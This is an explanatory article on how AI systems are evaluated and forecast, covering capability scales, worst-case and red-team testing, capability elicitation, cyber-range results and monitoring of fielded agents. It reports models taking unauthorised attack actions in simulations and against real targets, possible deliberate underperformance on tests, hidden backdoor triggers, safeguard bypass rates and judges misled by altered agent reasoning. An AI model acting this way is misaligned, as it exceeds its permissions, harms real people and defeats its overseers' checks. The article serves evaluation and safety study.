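S is a rule for scoring forecasts. One common choice is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. If every car trip either succeeds or fails, someone who forecasts 62.5 per cent for every trip will have an average loss of 0.23. For car A, a predictor that takes into account how winding the road is can have a much lower average loss.

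The definition includes the word "permitted" because a system is predictable only relative to a type of predictor and a budget of data and computing. A system that looks erratic today may become predictable when someone finds a better method. But some loss can be impossible to remove. If a system succeeds at random 70 per cent of the time, even the best forecast has an average loss of 0.21.

With a good predictor, evaluators can map what the paper calls the validity envelope, the largest set of cases in which the system succeeds often enough and the predictor is accurate enough. The user sets both limits. An unreliable system can still be useful inside its envelope. The paper reports an experiment in which GPT-3, an early language model, converted untidy data into a standard format. A small predictor estimated GPT-3's chance of success on each job before GPT-3 ran. Refusing every job with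 an estimated chance below 1 per cent avoided 46 per cent of the failures and lost only 1.5 per cent of the correct answers. This raised the share of correct answers from 55 per cent of all jobs to 69 per cent of those remaining.

Predictability alone is worth little, since a system that always fails is perfectly predictable. Buyers want a system that succeeds often and whose failures they can foresee, but they may have to accept less of one to get more of the other.

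### Capability profiles

To forecast performance on many different tasks, a predictor needs inputs that mean the same thing in all of them. How winding a road is, for example, has no bearing on whether a chatbot can answer a medical question. A capability profile aims to provide shared inputs by describing the level of difficulty a system can handle on each of several abilities. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, compare this to high jumping. Knowing that an athlete can clear two metres is more useful than knowing that she cleared 85 per cent of her attempts, because the percentage depends on the height of the bar.

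In the simplest case, success depends on one ability and one demand, measured on the same scale:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − demand)))

A system with ability 4 succeeds on 50 per cent of cases at demand 4, 88 per cent at demand 2 and 27 per cent at demand 5. It would score 57.5 per cent on a test with equal numbers of cases at demands 2 and 5, which is far from its success rate at either level.

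Reweighting could adapt that score to a buyer whose work is all at demand 5. If the work is at demand 6, there is no measured rate to reweight, but the formula still gives a forecast of 12 per cent. That forecast depends on success continuing to fall along the same curve, which nobody has checked at demand 6.

The largest attempt to build such profiles is by Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, which *Nature* published in 2026. They wrote 18 rubrics for rating a task's demands, each running from 0 (no demand) to 5 and above. Eleven cover mental abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover fields of knowledge, and two cover how unusual a task is and how long it takes. For example, a puzzle that asks where Sally will look for a marble that Anne moved while Sally was away might rate 4 for understanding other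 minds and 0 for reasoning about quantities.

GPT-4o, a language model, used the rubrics to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. On a sample of questions, its ratings agreed closely with the consensus of five people. The team then ran 15 language models on all the questions. They defined a model's ability on each scale as the demand level at which the model succeeds half the time, using only questions on which no other demand is higher.

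This measure of ability does not depend on how many hard questions a test contains. Meta's model Llama-3.1-405B scored 4.3 for knowledge of natural science and answered 62 per cent of the relevant questions correctly. If testers repeated the hardest of those questions 500 times, its accuracy would fall below 40 per cent, but its ability score would still be 4.3.

NIST's statistical model estimates a question's difficulty from how well a group of language models answers it, whereas the scales' rubrics need only the question's text, so evaluators can rate a new question before any model has tried it. The ratings also show which abilities a benchmark measures. One set of civil service exam questions was meant to test logical reasoning but also made heavy demands on several other abilities, so a low score on it would not be evidence of weak logic.

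### How well the scales predict

In the supplement to the *Nature* version, Zhou and colleagues argue that no fixed benchmark can represent everything people use a general-purpose model for, so evaluators have to predict performance on combinations of demands they never tested. To check whether their ratings made this possible, they trained a small predictor for each language model to predict from a question's ratings whether the model would succeed or fail. The inputs included a nineteenth rating, for how hard the answer is to guess. The team then held back whole tasks, and later whole benchmarks, and predicted the results on them.

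The table shows AUROC, the chance that the predictor gives a higher score to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect predictor 1. The figures are averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones.

| What the predictor uses | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
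| The question's text, read by a language model trained to predict success | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| A numerical summary of the question's words | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |

The demand ratings predict no better than the trained language model on familiar tasks, but they outperform it as tasks become less familiar, which is where a buyer most needs help. Their predicted probabilities were also close to the actual success rates, with an average gap of about 4 percentage points on new benchmarks, compared with 12 for the trained language model.

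Still, 0.75 means the predictor ranks a success and a failure in the wrong order one time in four. It is therefore more useful for estimating what share of a batch of work a model will get right than for deciding whether to trust a single answer.

Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, gives a higher figure of about 88 per cent accuracy on unfamiliar tasks for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. This seems to be the AUROC for familiar tasks, which is not a percentage of correct predictions. The AUROCs for those two models were 0.88 and 0.87 on familiar tasks, and 0.83 and 0.82 on new benchmarks.

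The forecasts in the table come from the trained predictors, not from subtracting demands from abilities as in the formula above. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that the demand ratings carry useful information, but weaker evidence that a profile of 18 abilities explains why a model fails. The team found that six of the ratings predict about as well as the full set.

### Matching AI systems to jobs

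In August 2026, Prunty and colleagues extended the method from benchmark questions to workplace activities. They profiled six AI systems from Google and OpenAI on 19,535 benchmark questions. They also asked 410 employees in six kinds of job, from warehousing to programming, which activities mattered most in their work. For each activity, each employee divided 100 points among five abilities according to how much the activity needed them.

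All six systems did best on factual knowledge, language and social understanding, and worst on planning actions and on reasoning about objects and how to use them. The employees rated planning as highly important in nearly every activity, so a system that seems impressive in conversation may be a poor fit for much of the work.

The study produces a score for how well each system suits each activity, which can help a firm decide where to run a pilot, but the score is not a probability of success. Employees said how important an ability was, not how much of it the job requires. For example, language may be the most important ability at a reception desk even though the conversations there are simple.

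The team tested its method on 20 simulated systems whose abilities it had set in advance, and the method ranked pairs of them correctly by suitability 90 per cent of the time. But the team used the same assumptions to generate the simulated answers and to analyse them, so the result shows only that the method is consistent. The team leaves testing on real tasks to future work.

One of those assumptions is about how abilities combine. Suppose a system has ability 4 in language and 1 in planning, and a job requires 2 in language and 3 in planning. If strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another, the surplus of 2 cancels the shortfall of 2, and the formula gives a 50 per cent chance of success. If the weakest ability decides the outcome, the chance is 12 per cent. Prunty and colleagues chose a rule between these extremes, which would give about 21 per cent here. They chose it because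 it worked best in the simulations, so a firm cannot yet know which of the three figures is right.

### Scoring the people who make the forecasts

If evaluators need to understand a system to forecast its behaviour, then testing their forecasts also tests their understanding. In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, Chan proposes running such tests and calls them prediction evaluations.

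In Chan's example, a developer submits a model and its test results to a regulator for approval. The regulator writes further tests of the same kind, with more varied inputs. It puts the developer's staff in a monitored setting where they cannot run these tests on the model. It then describes each test in detail, asks them to predict, yes or no, whether the model will succeed, and compares their answers with the results. If the staff do little better than chance, the regulator has reason to doubt their other claims about the model, and could ask for more testing, require closer monitoring or block the release.

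Chan puts chance at about 50 per cent for yes/no questions, but that standard can be far too easy to beat. If a model passes 90 of 100 tests, staff who predict a pass every time will be right 90 per cent of the time without understanding the model. Chan also suggests a better standard, comparing the developer with a control group that knows only basic facts, such as the model's size. The regulator could also ask for probabilities and use the Brier score. Forecasting a 90 per cent chance of a pass on each test would give an average loss of 0.09, so the developer would have to score lower than that.

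Underestimating a dangerous capability is usually worse than overestimating it, but if the regulator punishes only underestimates, developers will learn to exaggerate. Chan suggests also grading the reasoning behind each forecast, or penalising developers who overestimate repeatedly.

A record of good predictions would give some reason to trust the developer about untested conditions. Chan concedes that it might be simpler to skip the predictions and run more tests, but those would only show what happens in the conditions they include. Relying on a record of predictions is so far only a proposal, and it does not supply the operational profile that a forecast also needs.

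### What could go wrong with the scales and the predictors

The general scales have no upper limit in principle, but there is less evidence for them at the highest levels. Zhou and colleagues had few good questions at level 5 or above, and the best models still succeeded on many of those. The strongest model in the study, OpenAI's o1, got 84 per cent of the questions right, and predictions for it were among those that worsened most on new benchmarks, falling to 0.71. Much stronger models have appeared since. The team proposes to extend each rubric upwards, but until someone does that and tests the result, a forecast for a new model on very hard work is an extrapolation.

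Researchers also disagree about which abilities to include. Zhou and colleagues confined their work to text and did not fully cover navigation. Prunty and colleagues started with a different list of 18 abilities, but had to drop two because the two language models that rated the questions disagreed about them too often. One of the two was remembering to do something later, which many jobs require. The scales also measure what a model can do, not what it tends to do, such as whether it misleads users. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, which shares an author with the general scales paper, leaves extending the scales to such tendencies for future work.

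It is also unclear whether explaining a neural network's inner workings improves forecasts. In 2020, Porter and colleagues wrote that attempts to link parts of a network to image features were very laborious and had mixed success. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* mentions newer methods that separate a network's internal activity into parts that each have a single meaning, and suggests, as an idea for research, that engineers could use them to make networks more predictable. The success of the general scales is not evidence that explanation helps, because their predictors use no information about the model's internal workings. A prediction evaluation could test this by giving one group of forecasters a model's test results and another group the same results with an explanation of the network, then comparing their scores.

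The predictor may also fail on the same cases as the system. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* explains why with the example of a classifier that gives every input the same label. If software labels every X-ray "normal", anyone can predict its output, but predicting its mistakes means finding the X-rays that are not normal, which is the job the software was meant to do. Using a model to rate questions has a similar weakness. GPT-4o rated the questions in the general scales study and was also one of the 15 models tested on them. If it misses the trap in a question, it may rate the question as easy and then answer it wrongly. Prunty and colleagues reply that rating a question is a different task from answering it, and that people wrote the rubrics. This is reasonable where people can check the ratings, but less so as the questions become too hard for people to check.

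Predictors that learn from test records also share the gaps in those records. On new benchmarks, the predictor that used a summary of each question's words scored 0.40 for GPT-4o, so it ranked failures above successes more often than not. Similarly, if engineers trained a predictor on test drives of the car that finds the road's edge by a rise in the ground, and no drive went near a cliff, the predictor could forecast a safe trip along one. Someone could still catch the mistake by finding out how the car detects the edge, if the maker allowed it.

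## The case for searching out the worst outcomes

An evaluator can ask how the car might kill its passengers and test those situations first. If cliff roads are a worry, the evaluator can test the car on one without waiting for a random sample to include it, or for somebody to work out how the car detects the edge of the road. People who favour this approach look for the most harmful behaviour a system is capable of and for the upper limit of its abilities.

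The argument for searching out the worst outcomes is that a few rare ones can do most of the harm. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 million answers a year. One answer in 100 contains a mistake that costs the user $10, for a total of $10 million. A single answer helps somebody carry out an attack that costs $1 billion. That answer does 99 per cent of the year's harm, but a random test of 10,000 answers has only one chance in 10,000 of including it. These figures are invented, and if the chatbot's worst answers were only embarrassing, the ordinary mistakes would matter more. The argument is therefore strongest for systems that control something dangerous or could help someone commit a serious crime.

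### Tracing how a fault becomes harm

Hazard analysis traces how a fault, such as a neural network outputting a wrong score, could lead to harm in the whole system. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) defines two standard methods. A fault tree works backwards from the harm to the combinations of failures that could cause it. An event tree follows the possible consequences of one failure, branching at each safeguard according to whether it works.

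For the X-ray tool, a fault tree might start from a patient with an urgent finding whose X-ray waits twelve hours before a radiologist opens it. In one branch, the tool misses the case, the queue is more than twelve hours long, and nobody on the ward phones the radiologist. Suppose the tool misses 480 urgent cases a year, 5 per cent of them arrive when the queue is that long, and ward staff phone the radiologist for three-quarters of those. Then 480 × 0.05 × 0.25 = 6 patients a year come to harm this way. But ward staff are probably busiest on the nights when the queue is longest. If they phone for only a quarter of the patients on those nights, the number rises to 18.

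An event tree might start with the software stopping at 2 a.m. An alarm may or may not alert the staff. The new X-rays may stay in order of arrival, or they may pile up behind those that the tool has already scored. In the second case the hospital is worse off than if it had never bought the tool, but it can prevent this by changing one rule in the queue software. The fault lies outside the neural network, so no test of the network would have revealed it.

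### Trying to make the system fail

Hazard analysis identifies ways a system might fail. In adversarial testing, a group often called a red team tries to make the system fail, so each success proves that the failure is possible. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter on US Air Force systems, recommends imitating an enemy at every stage, from the collection of training data to retraining in the field. It also warns that ordinary break-ins through the surrounding software and networks may be a larger risk than attacks aimed at the AI. A red team that attacks only the neural network could miss the easiest way in.

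Testers cannot rule out every failure by searching for it. An enemy who tampers with training data can plant a hidden trigger, so that the model misbehaves only when the trigger appears, and testers cannot try every possible trigger. The National Academies committee therefore wants a monitor to run while the model is in use. Testers would plant a trigger themselves and check that the monitor detects the resulting misbehavior. This could show that the monitor works against a planted trigger, but not that the model has no other hidden triggers.

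### Finding the most a model can do

The worst outcome from a language model often depends on how much it could help someone who wants to do harm. Capability elicitation is the effort to find the most a model can do by giving it good tools, well-chosen prompts, several attempts and plenty of computing time, or by training it further on the task.

The way testers elicit a model's abilities can greatly change the result. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) cites a test in which the language model GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5 per cent of a set of software flaws. When other researchers gave the same model better tools, it exploited 71 per cent in a single attempt and 100 per cent when allowed several attempts.

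The number of attempts matters even when the tools stay the same. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network. The attack has 32 steps and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. An evaluator who had tried only once would probably have reported that the model could not finish the attack.

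A model that passes a test has the ability being tested, but a model that fails may have it too, because the evaluators may not have tried the right methods. Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, conclude that tests can set a lower limit on a model's abilities but not an upper one. Evaluators may not need the upper limit when they assess misuse by people, because it is enough to get more out of the model than any attacker could. They can have advantages that attackers lack, such as a version of the model without safety training, but they lose those advantages if someone steals the model or its developer publishes it. When they assess harm that a model might do on its own initiative, there is no human attacker to outdo, so they would have to come close to the model's true limit.

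### Inferring safety from failure

Evaluators cannot let a model attack a real power company to see whether it would succeed. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, describe the reasoning that developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have used instead. In outline:

1. Name a route by which the model could cause serious harm.
2. Work out which abilities that route requires.
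3. Build proxy tasks, which are safe tasks that require the same abilities.
4. Try hard to get the model to do them.
5. If it fails, infer that the harm is out of its reach. If it succeeds, hold the model back or add safeguards.

How reassuring a failure is depends on how often a dangerous model would also fail. Let h be the chance, before testing, that the model has the dangerous ability, and m the chance that a model with the ability would fail the proxy tasks anyway. If a model without the ability always fails, then

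P(ability | failure) = hm / (hm + 1 − h)

Suppose h, the chance before testing that the model has the ability, is 20 per cent, and a model with the ability succeeds in 3 attempts out of 10, as Claude Mythos Preview did. After one failed attempt, the chance that the model has the ability is still 15 per cent. After ten failures it is below 1 per cent, if the attempts fail independently. But if there is a 10 per cent chance that the evaluators' tools are too poor for any attempt to succeed, ten failures leave a 3 per cent chance that the model has the ability, and even a thousand leave more than 2 per cent.

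Developers use similar reasoning about models they have not yet built. They look for precursor abilities, which they expect to appear before the dangerous ones, and plan to stop or add safeguards when a model shows these precursors. Barnett and Thiergart list three assumptions behind the inference for existing models. For future models, they apply the same three to precursors and add four more.

| Assumption | How it could fail |
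|---|---|
| Evaluators have considered every relevant route to harm | An attacker, or the model itself, finds another |
| A model that fails the proxy task cannot do the harmful one | The harm can come about in a way that does not need the tested ability |
| Evaluators have elicited the model's full ability | Better tools would have turned failure into success, or the model underperformed on purpose |
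| *Future models only:* precursor abilities come before dangerous ones | Both appear together because they have a common cause |
| *Future models only:* the gap between them is long enough to notice | The dangerous ability arrives before the next round of tests |
| *Future models only:* evaluators track everything that makes models more capable | Better data or algorithms add ability without more computing power |
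| *Future models only:* evaluators can turn all this into accurate forecasts | A new method breaks the trend |

Barnett and Thiergart thought that, with enough expertise, developers might be able to justify the first three for human misuse, but they saw no way to do so for models acting on their own.

Since 2024, proxy tasks have become more realistic. Ghanem explains in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (2025) that the institute moved from puzzles written for hacking competitions to simulated networks because the puzzles were too simple and unrealistic. Evaluators have also begun to test what models tend to do as well as what they can do. AISI reported in September 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took unauthorised attack actions in simulations more often than the company's earlier models. Such tests can reveal bad behaviour but cannot rule it out. They can also be dangerous. AISI has disclosed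 that AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations during one routine cyber evaluation.

The largest change is that developers can no longer count on the strongest models to fail at dangerous tasks. OpenAI rates a model's cyber ability as "Critical" if, for example, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI stated that it could not rule out this level. A developer in that position cannot argue that the model is incapable of the harm, so it has to argue that safeguards will keep people from using the ability. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5 per cent of requests in tests that try to get round its cyber safeguards, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Even so, if each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, someone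 who made eight attempts would have about an even chance of getting through at least once. OpenAI also monitors accounts and applies stricter limits to those it considers risky, which should make repeated attempts harder.

### Turning abilities into a risk estimate

Knowing what a model can do still does not tell anyone how much harm to expect. Murray and colleagues, led by researchers at the organisation SaferAI, estimated this for AI-assisted cybercrime. They described nine threat scenarios, each combining a type of attacker, a target and a method, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each scenario:

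expected harm per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

The chance of success is itself the product of the chances of completing each step of the attack, given that the attacker has completed the one before. Because the factors multiply, modest changes in them can have a large effect. If AI raised each of the four factors by half, the expected harm would be about five times as great.

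The team first estimated each factor without AI, from crime data and case studies. It then asked nine cybersecurity experts how the factors would change if attackers had a model that could solve particular tasks in two benchmarks of hacking ability. The experts covered one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms, in which criminals lock a firm's files or steal its data and demand payment. Each expert had to give up to 50 estimates, each with a range, so the team used a language model to simulate five different experts for the other eight scenarios. Finally, a computer drew random values from all these ranges to produce a distribution of total harm.

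With AI at the level of October 2025, expected harm rose in seven of the nine scenarios and fell in two, espionage and ransomware attacks on large firms. The language model's output attributed the decreases to AI tools hindering skilled attackers. The team also suspects a flaw in the method, because the language model's ranges were narrower than those in the estimates without AI, which pulled the averages down.

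The experts' and the language model's estimates for the small-firm ransomware scenario show how uncertain the totals are. Their probabilities were mostly close, differing by less than 6 per cent on average. But the model's figures for quantities, such as the number of attackers, were as much as 70 per cent lower, and the experts' estimate of the increase in total harm was in some cases more than ten times as high as the model's. A small number of very bad outcomes also pulled up the average of the experts' distribution, so that at least three-quarters of the outcomes were below it.

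Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They did not model extreme losses separately, although they think these may account for much of the damage. They also left out better defences and new kinds of attack, and assumed that attackers could bypass any safeguard. At present the method is most useful for locating disagreements, since anyone who rejects the total must say which factor is wrong.

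### The December 2026 cyber range

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes how two OpenAI models took control of the institute's hardest cyber range, a simulated company network for testing attacks. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has strong protections, and its designers did not plant a way in. AISI gave the models the goal of taking control of the company's research systems but did not tell them how to do it.

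Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it finished. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

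Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards. The network had automatic protection, but no person or AI was watching for intruders and responding to them. One of Windows' built-in protections was off because it did not work well in the simulation. A setup error also gave the models access to internal systems from the start, though without login details. The test therefore shows what the models can do once inside a network, but not whether they could have broken in from outside.

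Other conditions made the task harder. The models had no internet access or human guidance, and the network had none of the neglected old systems that many companies still run. AISI regards the result as a minimum and thinks better tools or a larger budget could improve on it.

Twelve successes out of twelve are also weaker evidence than they seem. In terms of the formula for benchmark scores, AISI asked one question twelve times. The result shows that GPT-6.2 Astra is reliable on this network, but not how often it would succeed on others. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes Peter Haigh, of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), as saying that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, or evade a capable security team. Haigh still thinks it possible, and perhaps likely,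 that the newest models could break into some British company networks unaided, but he bases this on what the NCSC knows about those companies' security as well as on the test.

The missing safeguards matter less for a forecast of 2027. Haigh expects that anyone will be able to download models with comparable abilities that year, and users can remove the safeguards from a model they run themselves. A company planning its defences should therefore take the results obtained without safeguards seriously.

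Zero Energy also bears on the assumptions about future models. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it. AISI had underestimated progress before. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 AISI thought the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut this estimate to 4.7 months, and newer models then beat that projection too. Barnett and Thiergart pointed out in 2024 that evaluators had no track record of such forecasts. AISI now has a short one, and its errors have been underestimates of progress.

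In the February estimate, each model could use up to 2.5 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy used 73 million, so evaluators using the February limit would probably have reported a failure.

Success on the range jumped from zero for one model to 100 per cent for its successor, with no earlier sign of improvement in the range results. Long tasks with a single pass mark tend to produce such jumps. A model that completes each of 32 steps 90 per cent of the time, and cannot retry, will finish 3 per cent of its runs. At 99 per cent per step, it will finish 72 per cent. Tests with several levels of difficulty can show progress earlier. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, success on the tasks labelled hard rose from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, and neither model solved any at the top level.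 The difficulty labels need checking, however, because GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly worse on the easy tasks than on the hard ones.

### Whether the worst case is a useful forecast

A worst-case test shows that a failure can happen, but gives little idea of how often it will. The number of failures a red team finds depends on its skill and on how long it searches. If ten people find 50 failures in one product and one person finds five in another, the counts don't show which product is safer. Rejecting every system with a known serious failure would probably rule out all of them.

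Recent attacks in Britain partly support this objection. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that the NCSC heard of more AI-assisted attacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears* reports that the attackers exploited old weaknesses and that their tools gave them no abilities that ordinary attackers lacked. But the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent. A search for the upper limit of AI's abilities could easily have missed this change, because the harm came from a larger number of ordinary attacks.

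Defenders of worst-case testing reply that past frequency is a poor guide when an opponent chooses the inputs. If one X-ray in a million confuses the tool by chance, the hospital group will see such an X-ray about once in five years. But if one message in a million gets a chatbot to help with an attack, and somebody finds and publishes it, thousands of people may send it the next day. Worst-case tests can also supply part of a frequency estimate. In the formula that Murray and colleagues use, a test like Zero Energy provides evidence about the chance of success and, through its cost of $168 a run, about how many attempts attackers could afford, but the number of people who want to attack has to come from other sources.

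This reply is weaker for accidents, since nobody is trying to make the X-ray tool miss a collapsed lung. Some hazards are so easy to remove that their frequency hardly matters. For example, the hospital can stop unscored X-rays from going to the back of the queue without knowing how often the software will fail. But to decide whether to pay for another radiologist at night, it needs to know how often a missed case will coincide with a long queue, and it can't learn that from one terrible example.

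## The case for gathering evidence after fielding

The hospital could learn how often a missed case coincides with a long queue by switching the tool on at one site and counting. People who favour gathering evidence in service argue that it is the only way to learn some of the most important facts about a system. They also argue that test results become outdated as the system, its users and its surroundings change. They therefore want to field a system in small steps and keep evaluating it for as long as it is in use.

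Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) argue in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* that many of the most consequential behaviours of AI systems emerge only after release. Inputs shift, users adjust to the outputs, and people find unplanned uses. For example, once radiologists learn that the X-ray tool puts urgent images first, they may read the rest of the queue less carefully. Tests on stored images cannot reveal that habit, and a short trial may end before it forms.

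The MOD has moved towards gathering evidence after fielding. It no longer wants to evaluate systems mainly to decide whether to accept them, partly because some may need updates within minutes or hours. It also thinks testing during exercises and operations is underused, and plans to develop test equipment that it can deploy with its forces.

### Fielding in steps

The hospital can begin with silent running, in which the tool scores every X-ray but nobody sees the scores and the queue stays in order of arrival. Radiologists read every image anyway, so the hospital can compare each score with the eventual report. With 4,000 urgent cases a year, three months would supply about 1,000, enough to estimate the share of them that the tool finds, to within about 2 percentage points. No patient would wait longer because of the tool's mistakes. But the hospital cannot learn from silent running how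 radiologists respond to flags or how reordering changes waiting times.

A limited release can show both. The tool goes live at one hospital or on one shift, and the group extends it if the results are good. The driverless taxi company Waymo introduced freeway trips this way. FOX 11's *Driverless Waymo taxis begin operating on Los Angeles freeways* reports that the company gave some riders access first and planned to add more over time.

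A small release limits harm, but it also limits what the hospital learns. Suppose a software fault delays one urgent case in 50, or 80 patients a year across the whole group. If the tool handles only 5 per cent of the group's X-rays for a month, it will process about 17 urgent cases, and there is a 71 per cent chance that the fault will delay none of them. One month without a delay is therefore weak evidence that the group can safely extend the release.

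In supervised use, a person checks each output before it takes effect. This makes the system safer and produces a record of corrections, but a 99 per cent approval rate could mean either that the system's proposals are good or that staff have stopped reading them. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends that organisations count the proposals operators reject and record the reasons. A hospital could also insert a few deliberately wrong proposals to see whether staff catch them.

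Once a system is live, its operators need to monitor its performance and check whether conditions are still inside its operating domain. Performance data may arrive late or never. A hospital knows within hours or days whether an X-ray showed a collapsed lung, but may wait years to learn whether a prediction of cancer was right. It can check conditions much sooner. If portable X-rays rise from a quarter of all images to a third, the tool may still work well, but the hospital can no longer rely on its old overall success rate.

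According to Vadlamani and colleagues, NIST divides monitoring after deployment into six categories: whether the system still does its job, whether its infrastructure works, how people use it, its security, its legal compliance and its wider effects on society. A hospital that monitored only whether the system still did its job would not notice that the night shift was ignoring the system's flags. The European Union's AI Act requires suppliers of high-risk systems to monitor them after sale.

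Operators also need a rollback plan for returning to the previous version or to the process the system replaced. For the X-ray tool, this could be a switch that puts the queue back in order of arrival, with an agreed rule about when to use it and who decides. Rollback can become harder over time. If the hospital has cut a radiologist from the night shift because the tool saved time, switching the tool off will leave patients waiting longer than they did before the hospital bought it.

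### Starting with the least risky work

Some systems are too dangerous to test live and too hard to simulate convincingly. Porter and colleagues suggest treating these like medical residents, who work under supervision while they train. Developers would train the system in all its skills, but the armed forces would certify and field it to use only the least risky one, under supervision. During that work, the system would record what it would have done if it had been allowed to use its riskier skills. If those choices were sound, testers would clear it for riskier work and gradually reduce the supervision.

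The sentry robot, for example, could guard a base with its weapon disabled. It would raise an alarm when someone approached and record whether it would have fired. Officers could then check how often it would have shot a farmer. To make this possible, Porter and colleagues want systems to have built-in data recording and a secure way to collect and share the results. Exercises and missions could supply evidence that testers currently cannot get.

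The recordings matter because good performance on easy work may be a poor guide to performance on harder work. Supervisors have watched many residents progress, so they have some idea how well a resident's early work predicts later performance. They have no such experience with a new kind of AI system.

But a recorded choice does not show what would have happened next. If the robot had fired, people might have run or fired back, and the robot would have faced a new decision that is not in the recording. The method therefore works better for single decisions than for long sequences of actions. Somebody must also judge whether each recorded choice was right, which may take a lot of expert time.

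### Eight assumptions that agents weaken

Richard and colleagues examined how far existing test methods can justify using AI agents in military command and control (directing forces). They collected 240 test practices from 26 documents, mostly from the US, the UK and NATO, and interviewed a dozen experts. From descriptions of these practices, they identified eight assumptions about the system under test and argue that agents weaken all eight.

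| What the test methods assume | How an agent weakens the assumption |
|---|---|
| Testers can divide the system's behaviour into classes and sample each one | The agent constructs new actions, and similar-looking ones can have very different consequences |
| Testers know what inputs the system will receive | The agent chooses which sources to consult as it works |
| The system connects to a fixed set of tools and platforms | That set can grow after approval |
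| Repeated trials are independent samples of the same process | Each step affects the next, so small differences can grow |
| Evidence stays valid until someone declares a change | Memory changes the agent's behaviour without any declared change |
| The system's objective stays the same | The agent reorders its priorities as circumstances change |
| Tests of the parts are a good guide to the whole | Agents receive each other's outputs, which testers did not specify |
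| A person can understand the system and intervene in time | The agent may act too fast, or change too much, for its supervisor to keep up |

One of their examples is an agent that proposes moving military units. It might propose moving a maintenance unit between two support areas, or moving the unit that protects the main attack an hour before the attack begins. A tester who classes both proposals as "reassignments" and samples only one could easily miss the dangerous one.

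Testing the parts separately can also mislead. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker obtained unsafe outputs 43 per cent of the time by combining two models, but less than 3 per cent of the time by attacking either model alone.

Richard and colleagues conclude that public evidence does not support broad claims about how a whole agent system will behave. They think testers could support four narrower kinds of claim as methods mature. For a hospital agent that books follow-up scans, these might be:

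- The agent is dependable in one limited role, such as booking chest scans for adult outpatients.
- Evaluators can recognise a bad sequence of steps even if the result looks right, such as when the agent books the correct scan after opening another patient's records.
- Separate software blocks certain actions before they take effect, such as cancelling a scan without a doctor's approval.
- The agent's behaviour varies between repeated runs only within stated limits.

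The claim about blocking actions needs the least forecasting, because the software enforces the rule whatever the agent tries to do. But the claim covers only the actions somebody thought to restrict, and nobody can turn "book the appropriate scan" into a simple rule. Judging whole sequences of steps is harder. Evaluators often use language models as judges, but Richard and colleagues cite a study in which changing an agent's written reasoning without changing its actions raised the judges' false-positive rate by up to 90 per cent.

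When testing cannot remove uncertainty, Richard and colleagues want defined expiry conditions and an assigned owner for it. The hospital could decide that its evidence about the booking agent expires after three months, or sooner if it connects the agent to a new records system. A named manager would then have to renew the evidence or withdraw the agent. Without an owner, the hospital might keep relying on the old results because nobody had the job of questioning them.

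The review gives strong reasons not to treat an old test report as permanently valid. It is weaker evidence of how often agents fail in service, because the team inferred most of the problems from documents and did not test fielded agents. Secret military programmes may also have solved some of these problems. The team did not assess methods for testing human supervision or determine how much an agent's behaviour can change before its operators must retest it.

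### When an agent remembers

Suppose the booking agent keeps notes on past cases. In its first week, a consultant cancels several scans for patients over 80 because the scanner nearest their ward has broken down. The agent records that this consultant does not want scans for patients over 80, and stops booking them. It now behaves differently from when it passed its tests, but a hospital that retests only after updates would not retest it, because the model, software and version number are the same.

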